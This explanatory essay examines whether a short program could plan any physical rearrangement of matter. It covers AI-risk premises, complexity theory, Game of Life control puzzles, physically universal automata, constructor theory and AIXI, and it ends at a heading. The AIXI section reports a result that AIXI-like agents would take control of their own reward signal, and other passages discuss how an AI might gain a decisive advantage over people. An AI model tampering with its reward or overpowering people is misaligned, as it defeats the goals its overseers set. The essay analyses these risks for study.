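# Could a simple algorithm reshape the physical world, and would engineering difficulty stop it?

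## What exactly does the argument claim?

Some researchers who regard advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger hold that a fairly short computer program could work out how to rearrange matter to meet any goal someone can describe. The goal might be a cured patient, a cheaper bridge or a desert covered in self-copying solar factories. They think the main obstacle is that nobody has worked out the steps yet, and that a good enough program would do so. Critics answer that real engineering is too hard to compute, or that it depends on experiments that thinking cannot replace.

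The best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), comes closest to a current statement of the argument. They write that a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) could probably work out how to build machines atom by atom, because the job seems to them "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and because they expect the testing to be fairly short. They call this a best guess. Yudkowsky's older version had more detail. In it, a superintelligence learns to predict the shapes of proteins, emails DNA sequences to commercial labs, mixes the proteins it gets back to form a crude machine for building other machines, and develops nanotechnology from there in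 stages. A commenter quotes this passage beneath *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical essay by a physicist who writes as titotal.

Yudkowsky and Soares separate the question of what an AI could do, which this argument addresses, from the question of what it would aim at. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides intelligence into prediction, which is accurately expecting what will happen, and steering, which is choosing actions that lead to some outcome. Good predictors converge because they are all predicting the same world, but good steerers can aim at different outcomes, as two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war do. Someone can therefore believe that a program could rearrange a continent and still expect it to do only what its owners ask. The book discusses goals in separate chapters, which *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* describes as arguing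 that superintelligent machines would pursue ends and that no human would have intended those ends.

### Five premises

The argument depends on a chain of five premises, which use two terms. The target configuration is the arrangement of matter that someone asks for. A planner is a program that takes a goal and information about the world and returns actions meant to achieve the goal.

1. The laws of physics allow a small system to steer a large one, so that a modest machine in ordinary surroundings can set off a chain of events that ends in a vastly different arrangement of matter.
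2. A short program can plan for any goal that someone can describe.
3. That program can run on computers people can actually obtain, and finish while the answer still matters.
4. Engineering problems do not defeat it, either by taking too much computing or by demanding too much experiment.
5. People, or machines working for them, could find the program soon.

Premise 1 should not be read as covering literally every arrangement. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, notes that finite space and energy rule out some logically possible configurations. It also lists the power to "reshape matter arbitrarily" among the abilities that can't be taken for granted even in a superintelligence. A commenter on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, an essay about a simulated grid world, gives another reason. If two equally good planners share a world, and one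 is asked for a smiling face and the other for a frown, they cannot both succeed.

Premise 2 is the ambitious one. The essay *Deadly by Default* puts it most bluntly, saying that a superintelligent system could tell people which actions to take "to bring about any arbitrary possible goal". The usual evidence that anything so general could exist is the human brain. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) points out that brains can do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), although evolution never selected anyone for either. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about skyscrapers and moon rockets in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*. These examples are decent evidence that one system can handle many kinds of problem, but much weaker evidence that a short algorithm could, since a rocket engineer also relies on twenty years of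 schooling and centuries of other people's physics.

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI instead divides the argument into two claims. The first is that AIs will improve enormously once they automate AI research, which corresponds roughly to premises 2, 3 and 5. The second is that enough such AIs could then build things like near-light-speed spacecraft in a couple of years, which rests on premises 1 and 4. Epoch finds the first claim quite plausible, but objects that people have thought hard about how good the AIs might be and hardly at all about how difficult any particular technology is to develop. Its staff could name only one public analysis of the kind they want, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robot labour could double in a matter of weeks.

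People in this debate tend to argue about different premises. Yudkowsky and Soares defend nearly the whole argument. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues that a fairly simple learning procedure, of the kind he thinks the brain runs, would be enough on ordinary hardware. The essayist Gwern Branwen defends premise 4 against people who cite complexity theory. On the other side, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect AI to be a "normal technology" that spreads at a pace societies can absorb. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists, doubt that superior long-range planning would let an AI beat people who have AI tools of their own, and titotal doubts the claims about nanotechnology.

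### Short, fast and easy to find

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a machine to follow, and a program is an algorithm in a form a computer can run. Program length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given output or behaviour. Running time is the number of computing steps a program takes. Search effort is the work needed to find the program. Premise 2 concerns length, premise 3 running time and premise 5 search effort. A program can do well on any one of these and very badly on the others.

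Suppose the total cost of a 20-step construction job depends on the order of the steps. A few lines of code can find the cheapest order by generating every possible order, adding up the cost of each and keeping the best. There are 20 choices for the first step, 19 for the next and so on, which makes 20 × 19 × … × 1 (20!), or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A computer that checks a billion orders a second would need 77 years. The same code would take four thousandths of a second for ten steps and about 490 million years for 25. Any beginner could come up with this program, but it is useless past 17 or 18 steps.

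In 1962 Richard Bellman, and separately Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a better way. It works when the cost of a step depends only on which steps are already complete and which one came last. For each set of completed steps and each possible last step, the program stores the cheapest way of getting there and discards all the dearer ones. Twenty steps have about a million such sets, and the whole computation takes around 400 million operations, which is less than half a second. The code is perhaps a dozen lines longer. So running time fell by a factor of several billion while length hardly moved. (The method hits its own wall later on: 60 steps would take about 130,000 years.)

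How hard an algorithm is to find is also separate from how long it is and how fast it runs. Anyone can test whether a number is prime by trying one divisor after another, but this is slow. A method that is provably fast for every number takes only a few lines to write down, yet three computer scientists in Kanpur, India, found it only in 2002, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021). Good methods can stay undiscovered for a long time even when many people want them. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation behind much of signal processing, that for large enough inputs beats a method more than 60 years old, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. A plain table of answers, by contrast, is very quick to use but enormously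 long, and compiling it takes as much work as computing the answers themselves.

A proof that a short planner exists therefore settles little on its own. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, is short to write down, but no computer can run it exactly. Faster machines alone don't close that gap. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, observe that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in virtually every non-toy domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently.

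The word "short" is also ambiguous. A neural network has a learning algorithm, which is code, and weights, which are the numbers that store what it learned in training. The code can be short even when the number of weights is vast. Defenders who speak of a short planner mean that the code is short.

### Hard problems and single cases

Premise 4 uses complexity theory, the study of how running time grows as inputs get bigger. Theorists distinguish a problem, such as finding the cheapest order for any list of construction steps, from an instance, such as one job with 20 steps, and they sort problems into classes.

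P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can always answer in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Informally, these are the problems a computer can solve easily. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* defines NP as the problems whose yes answers come with a short certificate that a computer can check efficiently. "Is there an order that costs less than a million dollars?" is in NP, because anyone given such an order can add up its cost. Computational Complexity's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

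A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. PSPACE is a wider class, containing the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though possibly over a very long time. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called PSPACE-complete. Sliding-block puzzles of unlimited size are an example, and their shortest solutions may have too many moves for anyone to write out, let alone check.

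If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Whether they are equal was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity ranked it as the biggest in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Most theorists expect that P and NP differ. OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms that autumn for 3-SAT, a central NP-hard logic problem, but these do not settle the question, as Eurasia Review explains.

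If P does not equal NP, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly, but some large instances can still be solved. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of places is NP-hard, and for 24,978 places in Sweden the number of possible orders has about 99,000 digits. Keld Helsgaun found a route on 18 March 2003. By June researchers had established that no other route could improve on it by more than 69 units out of 855,597, and in May 2004 they proved that it was the shortest. The computing would have kept a single machine busy for about 85 years, close to the 77 years that brute force would need for only 20 steps. The fourteen months of work after March 2003 confirmed Helsgaun's route without improving it, so anyone who needed only a route and not a proof could have used it from the start.

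### What follows from less

The strong conclusion is that a short program will soon be able to bring about any reachable target configuration, and that engineering difficulty offers no protection. This conclusion needs all five premises. Without premise 5, it could be true but not at all urgent. Without premise 4, the planner might be superb at proving theorems and writing software but still fail at physical tasks. The word "short" in premise 2 is the easiest part to drop, because a long planner produced by training would be just as effective. Shortness matters mainly as a reason to think that somebody could find such a program, perhaps with little warning.

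Much still follows if the planner merely outperforms human engineers. Premise 1 then needs little further support, since human industry has already rearranged a fair part of the planet's surface. The planner need not handle every goal. It need not overcome NP-hardness either, because human engineers work under the same theorems and still build bridges. New technologies would arrive sooner than people alone could produce them, and whoever controlled the planner would have an advantage over those who did not. Epoch AI argues similarly that if a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones surely could, and that this conclusion requires no theory of superintelligence. Predicting when any of this might happen still requires some version of premise 5.

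The need for experiments is a bigger problem for this modest conclusion than difficulty is, because a planner that only thinks faster still has to wait for concrete to set. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that waiting for results would slow even a very fast thinker, but they expect better thinking to replace many of the tests.

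Yudkowsky and Soares also rely less on the strong conclusion than their critics sometimes suppose. They write in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that the nanotechnology guess "isn't critical" to the book, and in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* they suggest that strong superiority on one or two dimensions might be enough for a decisive advantage. Nintil's blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* goes further and grants nearly everything that pessimists about technology claim: no nanotechnology beyond what biology can do, no runaway self-improvement, and no persuasion better than a skilled con artist's. It argues that an AI with only speed, memory and superior strategic planning would still pose plenty of risk. The essay assumes that the AI has a hostile goal and that safety research has failed, so it addresses what such a system could do but offers almost no evidence about how likely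 one is. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors as an example of how much a modest advantage can achieve. The example is shaky because smallpox and a great many local allies also helped the conquistadors, and because an AI that is better than people at engineering may still be unable to defeat them.

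## Which physical configurations can be reached at all?

Premise 1 is that a small system can steer a large one into a vastly different arrangement. Some arrangements are impossible for any planner to reach, most clearly those that would violate conservation laws. No machine can change the total electric charge of a closed system, so nobody can turn a neutral planet into a ball of pure electrons without leaving an equal positive charge somewhere else. These laws do not fix how atoms are arranged, however. The physicist David Deutsch points out in *Constructor Theory* (2012) that although an isolated crystal keeps both its energy and the pattern of its atoms, a suitable machine could change the pattern, but no machine could change the energy without drawing on something outside.

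A further limit is the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of a closed system doesn't fall. Entropy here is the number of bits needed to specify a system's exact microscopic state once its large-scale properties are known. A planner can therefore tidy one place only by pushing disorder somewhere else, usually as heat. The minimum energy this takes is small. In the 1960s, Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature (Janzing and Wocjan, 2017, *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?*). At room temperature that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The exact state of a gram of water takes about 4 × 10²³ bits to specify, and erasing that many bits would take around 1,200 joules, which an electric kettle uses in half a second.

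Because nothing travels faster than light, nothing anyone does today can affect anything more than a light year away within a year. At shorter distances, the rate at which energy can be supplied determines how long a change takes. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity, for example, would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules. The Sun emits that much energy in eight days, but the sunlight that falls on the Earth would take 45 million years to supply it.

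### Most arrangements have no short description

A row of n switches has 2ⁿ possible states. Anyone who wants a particular state has to describe it, and a description is a string of bits. Counting the empty string, there are 2^(n−k+1) − 1 strings of at most n − k bits. Even if each described a different state, they would cover fewer than one in 2^(k−1) of the states. So fewer than one state in 1,024 has a description at least 11 bits shorter than a plain list of the switch settings, and fewer than one in 10³⁰ has a description at least 101 bits shorter.

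Specifying the exact state of a gram of water would take about 50 billion times as much information as a one-terabyte design file holds. Nearly all arrangements of matter are therefore ones that nobody could ever specify. In the claim that a planner could reach an arbitrary configuration, "arbitrary" can only mean "any target with a short enough description".

This does little to weaken the argument, because Premise 2 covers only goals that someone can describe. A person who orders a bridge doesn't care where each atom goes, so an enormous number of microscopic states would count as success.

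### The control question

In 2021 Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, turned premise 1 into a question precise enough to answer. His question is set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise switches off. A cell that is off switches on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. These rules allow people to build working computers out of patterns of cells.

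Flint imagines a grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. Someone can choose the starting state of every cell in a 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ square in the top left corner. The other cells start at random, and the person can't see them before choosing. The goal is for the whole grid to look as much as possible like a giant smiley face after, say, 10⁶⁰ steps. The control question is whether any setting of the corner can achieve this.

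The corner is one part in 10²⁰ of the grid and has 2^(10⁴⁰) possible settings. For any given surroundings, each setting leads to exactly one final grid, so the corner can produce almost none of the 2^(10⁶⁰) conceivable grids. Flint therefore requires only that the final grid closely resemble a target that has a short description.

A reader soon showed that no pattern works in all surroundings. Suppose the opposite corner contains the same pattern rotated 180 degrees, and every other cell is off. The grid then looks the same after a half turn, and because the rules treat all directions alike, it always will. It can never become a smiley face, which looks different upside down. Flint therefore revised the question to ask for a pattern that works in at least 99% of surroundings. This also means the pattern need not cope with rival planners that arise by chance. A random grid of this size should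 contain about ten copies of any particular pattern that fits in a 14 by 14 square, but almost certainly none of a particular pattern much bigger than that, and nobody expects a planner to fit into 196 cells.

Debris is a harder problem. Random cells soon settle into small stable or blinking patterns, which hobbyists call ash. A machine growing out of the corner would have to clear the ash, and one stray cell can wreck most machines in Life. One hobbyist fired gliders (small patterns that travel diagonally) into a field of ash along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would on average destroy more ash than it made, but the gliders failed to clear a path.

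A clearing method doesn't have to be perfect, though. A contributor to the forum thread *Life inside the game of life* reckons that if self-copying machines do the clearing, their number will grow as long as each attempt fails less than half the time. By October 2021, hobbyists thought a workable method looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. They thought it might be reliable enough for a very slow smiley-face builder to succeed more than 99% of the time, but they had not fully proved one. Sceptics reply that the only way to find out what is in a patch of ash in Life is to fire something at it, which makes a new mess. The control question remained unanswered.

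Life also shows that a short description isn't enough to make a pattern buildable. Some stable patterns can exist only if they were there from the beginning. Nothing else ever turns into them, so no machine in Life can build them. The smallest that hobbyists had found by April 2025 has 154 live cells, according to the wiki page *Unique father problem*.

Unlike our own physics, Life destroys information. Many different grids lead to the same next grid, so a machine could in principle wipe an area clean without knowing what was in it. The known laws of motion are reversible, so different states always lead to different states. If everything outside the corner of a reversible grid were random, that randomness could be neither erased nor moved elsewhere. There are far more possible surroundings than grids that resemble a smiley face, and each must lead to a different grid, so hardly any could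 end up as a smiley face. Builders on Earth succeed because their surroundings are far from random. The Sun is a hot spot in a cold sky, and the Earth emits roughly twenty infrared photons for every photon of sunlight it absorbs, which carries disorder off into space.

### Does the job need intelligence?

Flint thinks one plausible way to draw the smiley face is to build an AI inside the grid, and conjectures that any pattern able to shape a region much larger than itself must perceive, think and act in a recognisably AI-like way.

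Several readers doubted this. They argued that ash is much the same everywhere, so a clearing routine that works in one place should work in all of them. A designer could build that routine into the starting pattern, along with fixed instructions for drawing the face, and nothing in the grid would need to think. Trees and bacteria, they added, also started small and reshaped the Earth without planning. Flint accepts trees and bacteria as examples of the same phenomenon, but replies that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, and rearranging the cosmos still seems to require something like an AI.

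The readers' objection is a good one against the conjecture, but it supports premise 1, because a job that a fixed mechanism can do is easier than one that needs a mind. Thinking is still needed, since a fixed mechanism draws only one picture and somebody had to design it.

### Universal constructors

One fixed machine can build many different things if it takes instructions. The mathematician John von Neumann designed such a machine, called a universal constructor, for a grid whose cells each have 29 possible states. It reads a tape that describes a pattern, extends an arm into nearby empty cells and writes the pattern there. The machine reproduces if the tape describes the machine itself and it also has a device for copying the tape.

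Paul Chapman built a prototype constructor for Life in 2004, according to the blog *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life*. It converts a recipe on a tape into a stream of gliders, whose collisions assemble the target. In theory it could build anything that gliders can build, including itself, although it could not copy the tape. Hobbyists later reduced the starting materials to 15 gliders, as *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* describes. The mathematician Adam Goucher had suggested that so few could be enough because the distance between the last glider and the constructor can encode the entire blueprint. The counting argument still holds, because the information is now in that distance. A blueprint of 1,000 bits needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different distances, so the last glider may have to start about 10³⁰¹ cells away.

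These constructors show that a machine of fixed size can build an unlimited variety of structures. They need an empty building site, no disturbances and a finished blueprint, and they can build only what their arms or gliders can assemble, which excludes the 154-cell pattern. They do not show whether chemistry allows a similar machine that works with atoms.

### Doing anything to anything

A constructor fills empty space, but Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, asked whether a world could exist where machines can do anything to whatever is already there. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change by local rules, as in Life. It is physically universal if, for any finite region and any transformation of the region's contents (such as rotating the pattern by 90 degrees), some setting of the cells outside will carry out the transformation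 just by letting the rules run for some number of steps. The same setting has to work whatever the region contains. Because the machinery is made of the same kind of cells as its target, other machinery can operate on it in turn.

Life fails this test because a lone live cell deep inside the region dies at the first step, and machinery outside can never detect that it existed. Some reversible automata also fail, because they allow walls that nothing can penetrate or break.

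Schaeffer (2014), in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, constructed the first automaton that passes. Its cells are either empty or hold a particle. Particles travel diagonally and pass through one another, except when exactly three of them meet in a 2 by 2 block. The machinery works in four stages:

1. All the particles in the target square fly out of it in four clouds, within a number of steps that Schaeffer can bound in advance.
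2. Other particles, placed outside beforehand, intercept the clouds and line up their contents as a column of bits.
3. Collisions that act as logic gates simulate the automaton in reverse to work out what the square originally held, compute what it should become, and simulate in reverse again to find which incoming particles would produce that result.
4. The machinery sends those particles in from four directions, and they meet to form the new contents at the chosen moment.

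Schaeffer estimates that a simple transformation of a 10 by 10 square would take about 50,000 steps. The time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the square and the number of logic gates the transformation needs. *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Salo and Törmä, 2015) describes a version on a line. *A Physically Universal Turing Machine* (2020) has a similar result for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

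So simple, reversible laws can permit complete control of a region, but the theorem assumes someone can set every relevant cell outside the region exactly. Schaeffer's supervisor, Scott Aaronson, calls the construction "wildly sensitive to the tiniest amount of noise" in a blog post also titled *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*. It also requires complete knowledge and control of the starting state, which Aaronson notes nobody has in practice. He doesn't know whether our own universe is physically universal.

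Janzing (2018) proved in *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface* that this assumption cannot simply be dropped. Suppose people can set only the average density of each kind of cell over large regions, just as our hands can set only the bulk properties of a tool. Shifting the whole apparatus one cell to the right hardly changes these densities, so the shifted apparatus still counts as correctly set up and should still do the same thing to the same cell. But the rules are the same everywhere, so its effect must also shift one cell to the right. An instruction like "flip this cell and leave its neighbour alone" is therefore impossible.

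Yet people can move single atoms with scanning tunnelling microscopes, even though the hands operating them are far less precise. Janzing suggests that the definition should refer to positions relative to the apparatus, but finds it surprisingly hard to say how. Technology reached this precision in stages, from hand axes to hammers to lathes to ion traps, with each tool helping to make a more precise one. Janzing leaves open the problem of finding a model that describes this process properly.

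Complete control also makes things hard to preserve. Because the surroundings can change any cell, no cell can be permanently protected from them. Janzing proved that in a physically universal automaton, no finite setup can keep a region in a chosen state forever. Janzing and Wocjan showed that in Schaeffer's automaton, switching a single cell on and off n times takes an apparatus whose width grows at least in proportion to n. They don't know whether this is true of every physically universal automaton. A planner in Schaeffer's automaton could draw its smiley face, but keeping the face there for longer would take more preparation.

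### Whatever physics permits

Deutsch and his fellow physicist Chiara Marletto start from the actual laws of physics instead of inventing new ones. Their constructor theory aims to restate all of physics in terms of which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, such as a catalyst or, approximately, a factory. A transformation is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to do so. For example, Deutsch says that turning a structure built like the Eiffel Tower into a billion toy models of itself is a proper task, as long as the specification includes the energy source and the waste.

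A related principle, which would support premise 1, is that any transformation the laws of physics permit can be achieved with the right knowledge. Deutsch argues that if a transformation could not be achieved no matter what anyone knew, that regularity would itself be a law of physics.

With "possible" defined this way, the principle is almost automatically true, but it is weak because it sets no limit on time, cost or the knowledge required. A transformation could be possible and still need more knowledge than anyone could gather before the Sun burns out. Deutsch's composition principle is more substantial. It holds that any network of possible tasks, where some tasks' outputs become others' inputs, is itself a possible task. If that is right, a long chain of feasible engineering steps never adds up to something that physics forbids. But Deutsch and Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory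 of Information*, describe all the theory's principles, including this one, as conjectures that other laws of physics obey, and physicists were still working on how to test the theory in *Tests of constructor theory* (2026).

### What a controller has to know

Deutsch's principle doesn't put a number on knowledge. For one kind of knowledge, information about the present state of the thing being controlled, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, do. They compare a blind controller, which acts without looking, with one that looks first, and measure success by how far each reduces the system's entropy. Their bound is

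ΔH(looking) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I

where ΔH(looking) is the reduction that a controller achieves when it looks first, ΔH(blind) is the most that a blind controller can achieve, and I is the information, in bits, that looking provides. Each bit of information buys at most one extra bit of order.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and an operator who wants it off can only flip it or leave it alone. Flipping it without looking leaves the one bit of uncertainty unchanged. An operator who looks gains one bit and can make sure the switch is off. A sensor that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits. An operator who relies on it ends up with the switch off 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. This is the least the bound allows, so a cleverer operator could not do better with the same sensor. With ten such switches and perfect readings of only three, the chance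 of getting all ten off is one in 128.

The bound matters less when blind action is powerful. A lever can force every switch off without any readings, though it must release heat by Landauer's principle, and a bulldozer can clear a site without a survey of every stone. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines the blind term as the best that blind action could do from any starting distribution of states, not just the actual one.

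*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that the bound also applies to a single step. A controller that keeps measuring can therefore keep benefiting from it, and in a chaotic system it has to keep measuring. For example, the logistic map replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x) at every step, and a small uncertainty about x doubles on average each time. A controller that can only nudge this system needs about one new bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing, and calculation cannot replace those bits.

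However, the inequality does not link the size of the controller to the size of what it moves. For example, one bit can determine whether a construction crew dams a river.

### How much of the premise survives

Premise 1 holds for targets that people would ask for. Such a target has a short description and leaves most microscopic details unspecified. It must obey the conservation laws and fit the energy and time available, and someone may have to maintain it afterwards. No known law of physics rules out curing a patient, building a cheaper bridge or filling a desert with solar factories.

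No one has proved the stronger claim that a modest machine in ordinary surroundings can reach every target meeting those conditions. Von Neumann's machine needs a clean site, Schaeffer's needs perfect information about its surroundings, and the composition principle is an attractive guess. The 154-cell pattern shows that the claim is false in at least one simple world.

The best evidence that small systems can set off changes on the scale of a planet is historical. Bacteria added oxygen to the atmosphere, and humans, who started with hand axes, now move more soil and rock than rivers do. But the bacteria took hundreds of millions of years and had no goal, and humans have usually faced opposition from others who wanted something else.

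## Can a short program plan for any goal if computing time is free?

The program that tried every order of a 20-step construction job was short, but someone had to specify beforehand how the cost depends on the order. A planner for any describable goal (premise 2) can't rely on being given such information, so it has to learn how the world responds to its actions while it is acting. AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter defined in 2000, learns and acts at the same time, and with unlimited computing it comes close to being such a planner.

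### Weighing every possible world

AIXI builds on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method starts with every program that some fixed computer can run, each a possible source of the data. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far, then makes the prediction with most of the remaining weight.

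Suppose a 1,000-bit program is generating a string of bits. Its weight is 2^(−1000), and no data will ever rule it out. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1 (provided no program is the beginning of another), and each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining weight. After 1,001 mistakes, at most 2^(−1001) would remain, which is less than the true program's weight. So the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the string is. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that moving to a different computer changes such limits only by a constant.

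No real computer can do the striking out exactly, because no general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing for a billion years will eventually print its next bit or run forever without printing it.

### The definition

AIXI adds actions and rewards to this. In each cycle the agent acts, and the world returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. People who want a bridge would have to arrange for the reward to arrive when the bridge is standing. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version:

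aₖ = argmax[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ[q] 2^(−ℓ(q))

The square brackets show what each operation ranges over.

- k is the current cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- aₖ is the action in cycle k, oₖ the observation that follows it and rₖ the reward.
- q is a program that might be the world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- The last sum includes only the programs that would return exactly o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ in response to the actions a₁ … aₘ. The part of that sequence up to the present is what has really happened, so programs that contradict experience drop out.
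- Each Σ over observations and rewards adds up everything the world might return, and each max picks the best action at that point. The argmax at the front is the action that achieves the maximum now.

The calculation works backwards. It finds the best last action for every possible history, then the best action before that, and so on to the present.

### Three worlds and two levers

An agent might have a left lever and a right lever, and only three programs that could be its world. In all three, pulling the left lever at the start gives a reward of 3.

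- World A takes 3 bits to write. The right lever pays nothing.
- World B takes 4 bits. The right lever pays 10.
- World C takes 5 bits. The right lever pays nothing, and pulling it once stops all payments forever.

The weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. Scaled so that they add up to 1, they become probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

If the agent has one pull left, the left lever is worth 3 and the right lever is worth 10 × 2/7, or about 2.86, so it pulls left. If it has two pulls left, pulling left twice gives 6. Pulling right first gives 20 in world B, because the agent sees the reward of 10 and pulls right again. In the other worlds it sees no reward and switches to the left lever, which then gives 3 in A and nothing in C. The average is (2 × 20 + 4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/7, or about 7.43, so the agent pulls right. With ten pulls left, pulling right first is worth 44, compared with 30 for always pulling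 left.

The agent tries the right lever because it will have time to use what it learns, even though nobody programmed it to experiment. AIXI does the same calculation with infinitely many programs instead of three.

Whether this works for any goal depends on the reward. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) describes Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's result that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take control of their own reward signal instead of earning it. Such an agent could get its reward whether or not the bridge was standing. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter had expected AIXI to resist tampering with its reward because he thought doing so was unlikely to help it survive. Hibbard's remedy is to replace the reward with a formula that scores the state of the world as the agent models it. Someone must then write a formula for "the bridge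 is standing", which is much harder than stating the goal in words.

### What computable versions cost

Several relatives of AIXI can run on an ordinary computer, at least in the sense that they would eventually finish.

Leonid Levin's 1973 universal search handles problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each ℓ-bit program a 2^(−ℓ) share of the computer's time, checks each output and stops at the first correct answer. If some ℓ-bit program could find and check an answer in t steps, the search needs at most about 2^ℓ × t steps.

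At 8 bits per character, an 80-character line of code is 640 bits long, so there are 2^640, or about 5 × 10¹⁹², possible programs of that length. A computer that had run at a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵ steps by now, enough to run every 118-bit program (about 15 characters) for one step. There are around 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible programs of one kilobyte.

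Levin search can't plan a life, because the only way to check a plan of that kind is to live it. Hutter's AIXItl gets around this with proofs. It takes a limit l on program length, a limit t on running time and a limit on the length of proofs, and works like this:

1. Before acting, it generates every possible proof up to the length limit. It keeps each program for which it finds a proof that the program never overestimates the reward it will earn.
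2. It discards the programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs for at most t steps. Each one returns an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

AIXItl takes about t × 2^l steps per decision, and the search for proofs beforehand usually takes far more, since a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. Hutter showed that AIXItl's estimates are at least as high as those of any program within the length and time limits that has a short enough proof, but a good program might have no such proof. A program may also do badly when it has to continue another program's plan, as a chess player might when taking over someone else's game.

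AIXItl's length grows only with the logarithm of the three limits, because it stores little besides those numbers. So if a one-megabyte program could outplan the world's engineers and had a suitable proof, AIXItl could plan just as well while remaining very short, given roughly 2^8,000,000 times the computing.

The exponential factor doesn't have to multiply the running time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, moves it into a one-off cost. The algorithm starts from a formal specification of a problem. It spends 10% of its time going through proofs in search of programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit, 10% calculating those limits for the case in hand, and 80% running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. Its total time is at most

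5 × t + d × s + c

where t is the time limit of any program with such a proof, s is the time it takes to calculate that limit, and d and c are constants that don't depend on the size of the case. If someone could prove that an undiscovered way of multiplying large tables of numbers beats every known one, Hutter's algorithm would already be within a factor of five of it on large enough tables. (The "shortest" in the title refers to a further result that the fastest program for a function is also among the shortest that provably compute it.)

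The drawback is the size of the constant c, which is more than 40 × 2^(length of the proof). For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, that is over 10³⁰² steps. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous". The algorithm also needs an exact specification, and Hutter says it doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. An engineer could perhaps write an exact specification for a cheaper bridge, but hardly for a cured patient.

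In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) tries to eliminate these constants, which typically far exceed 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in Levin's and Hutter's methods. A Gödel machine starts with any ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. When it proves that rewriting its code in a particular way would bring more reward than leaving it unchanged, it makes the rewrite. It can rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, so it could in principle speed up the part that makes the other methods slow.

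However, there is no theorem about how soon the machine will find its first useful proof, and it must ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. That seems wrong about engineering, since programmers improve code all the time by trying a change and measuring what happens, and hardly ever prove anything about it.

### What the theorems prove

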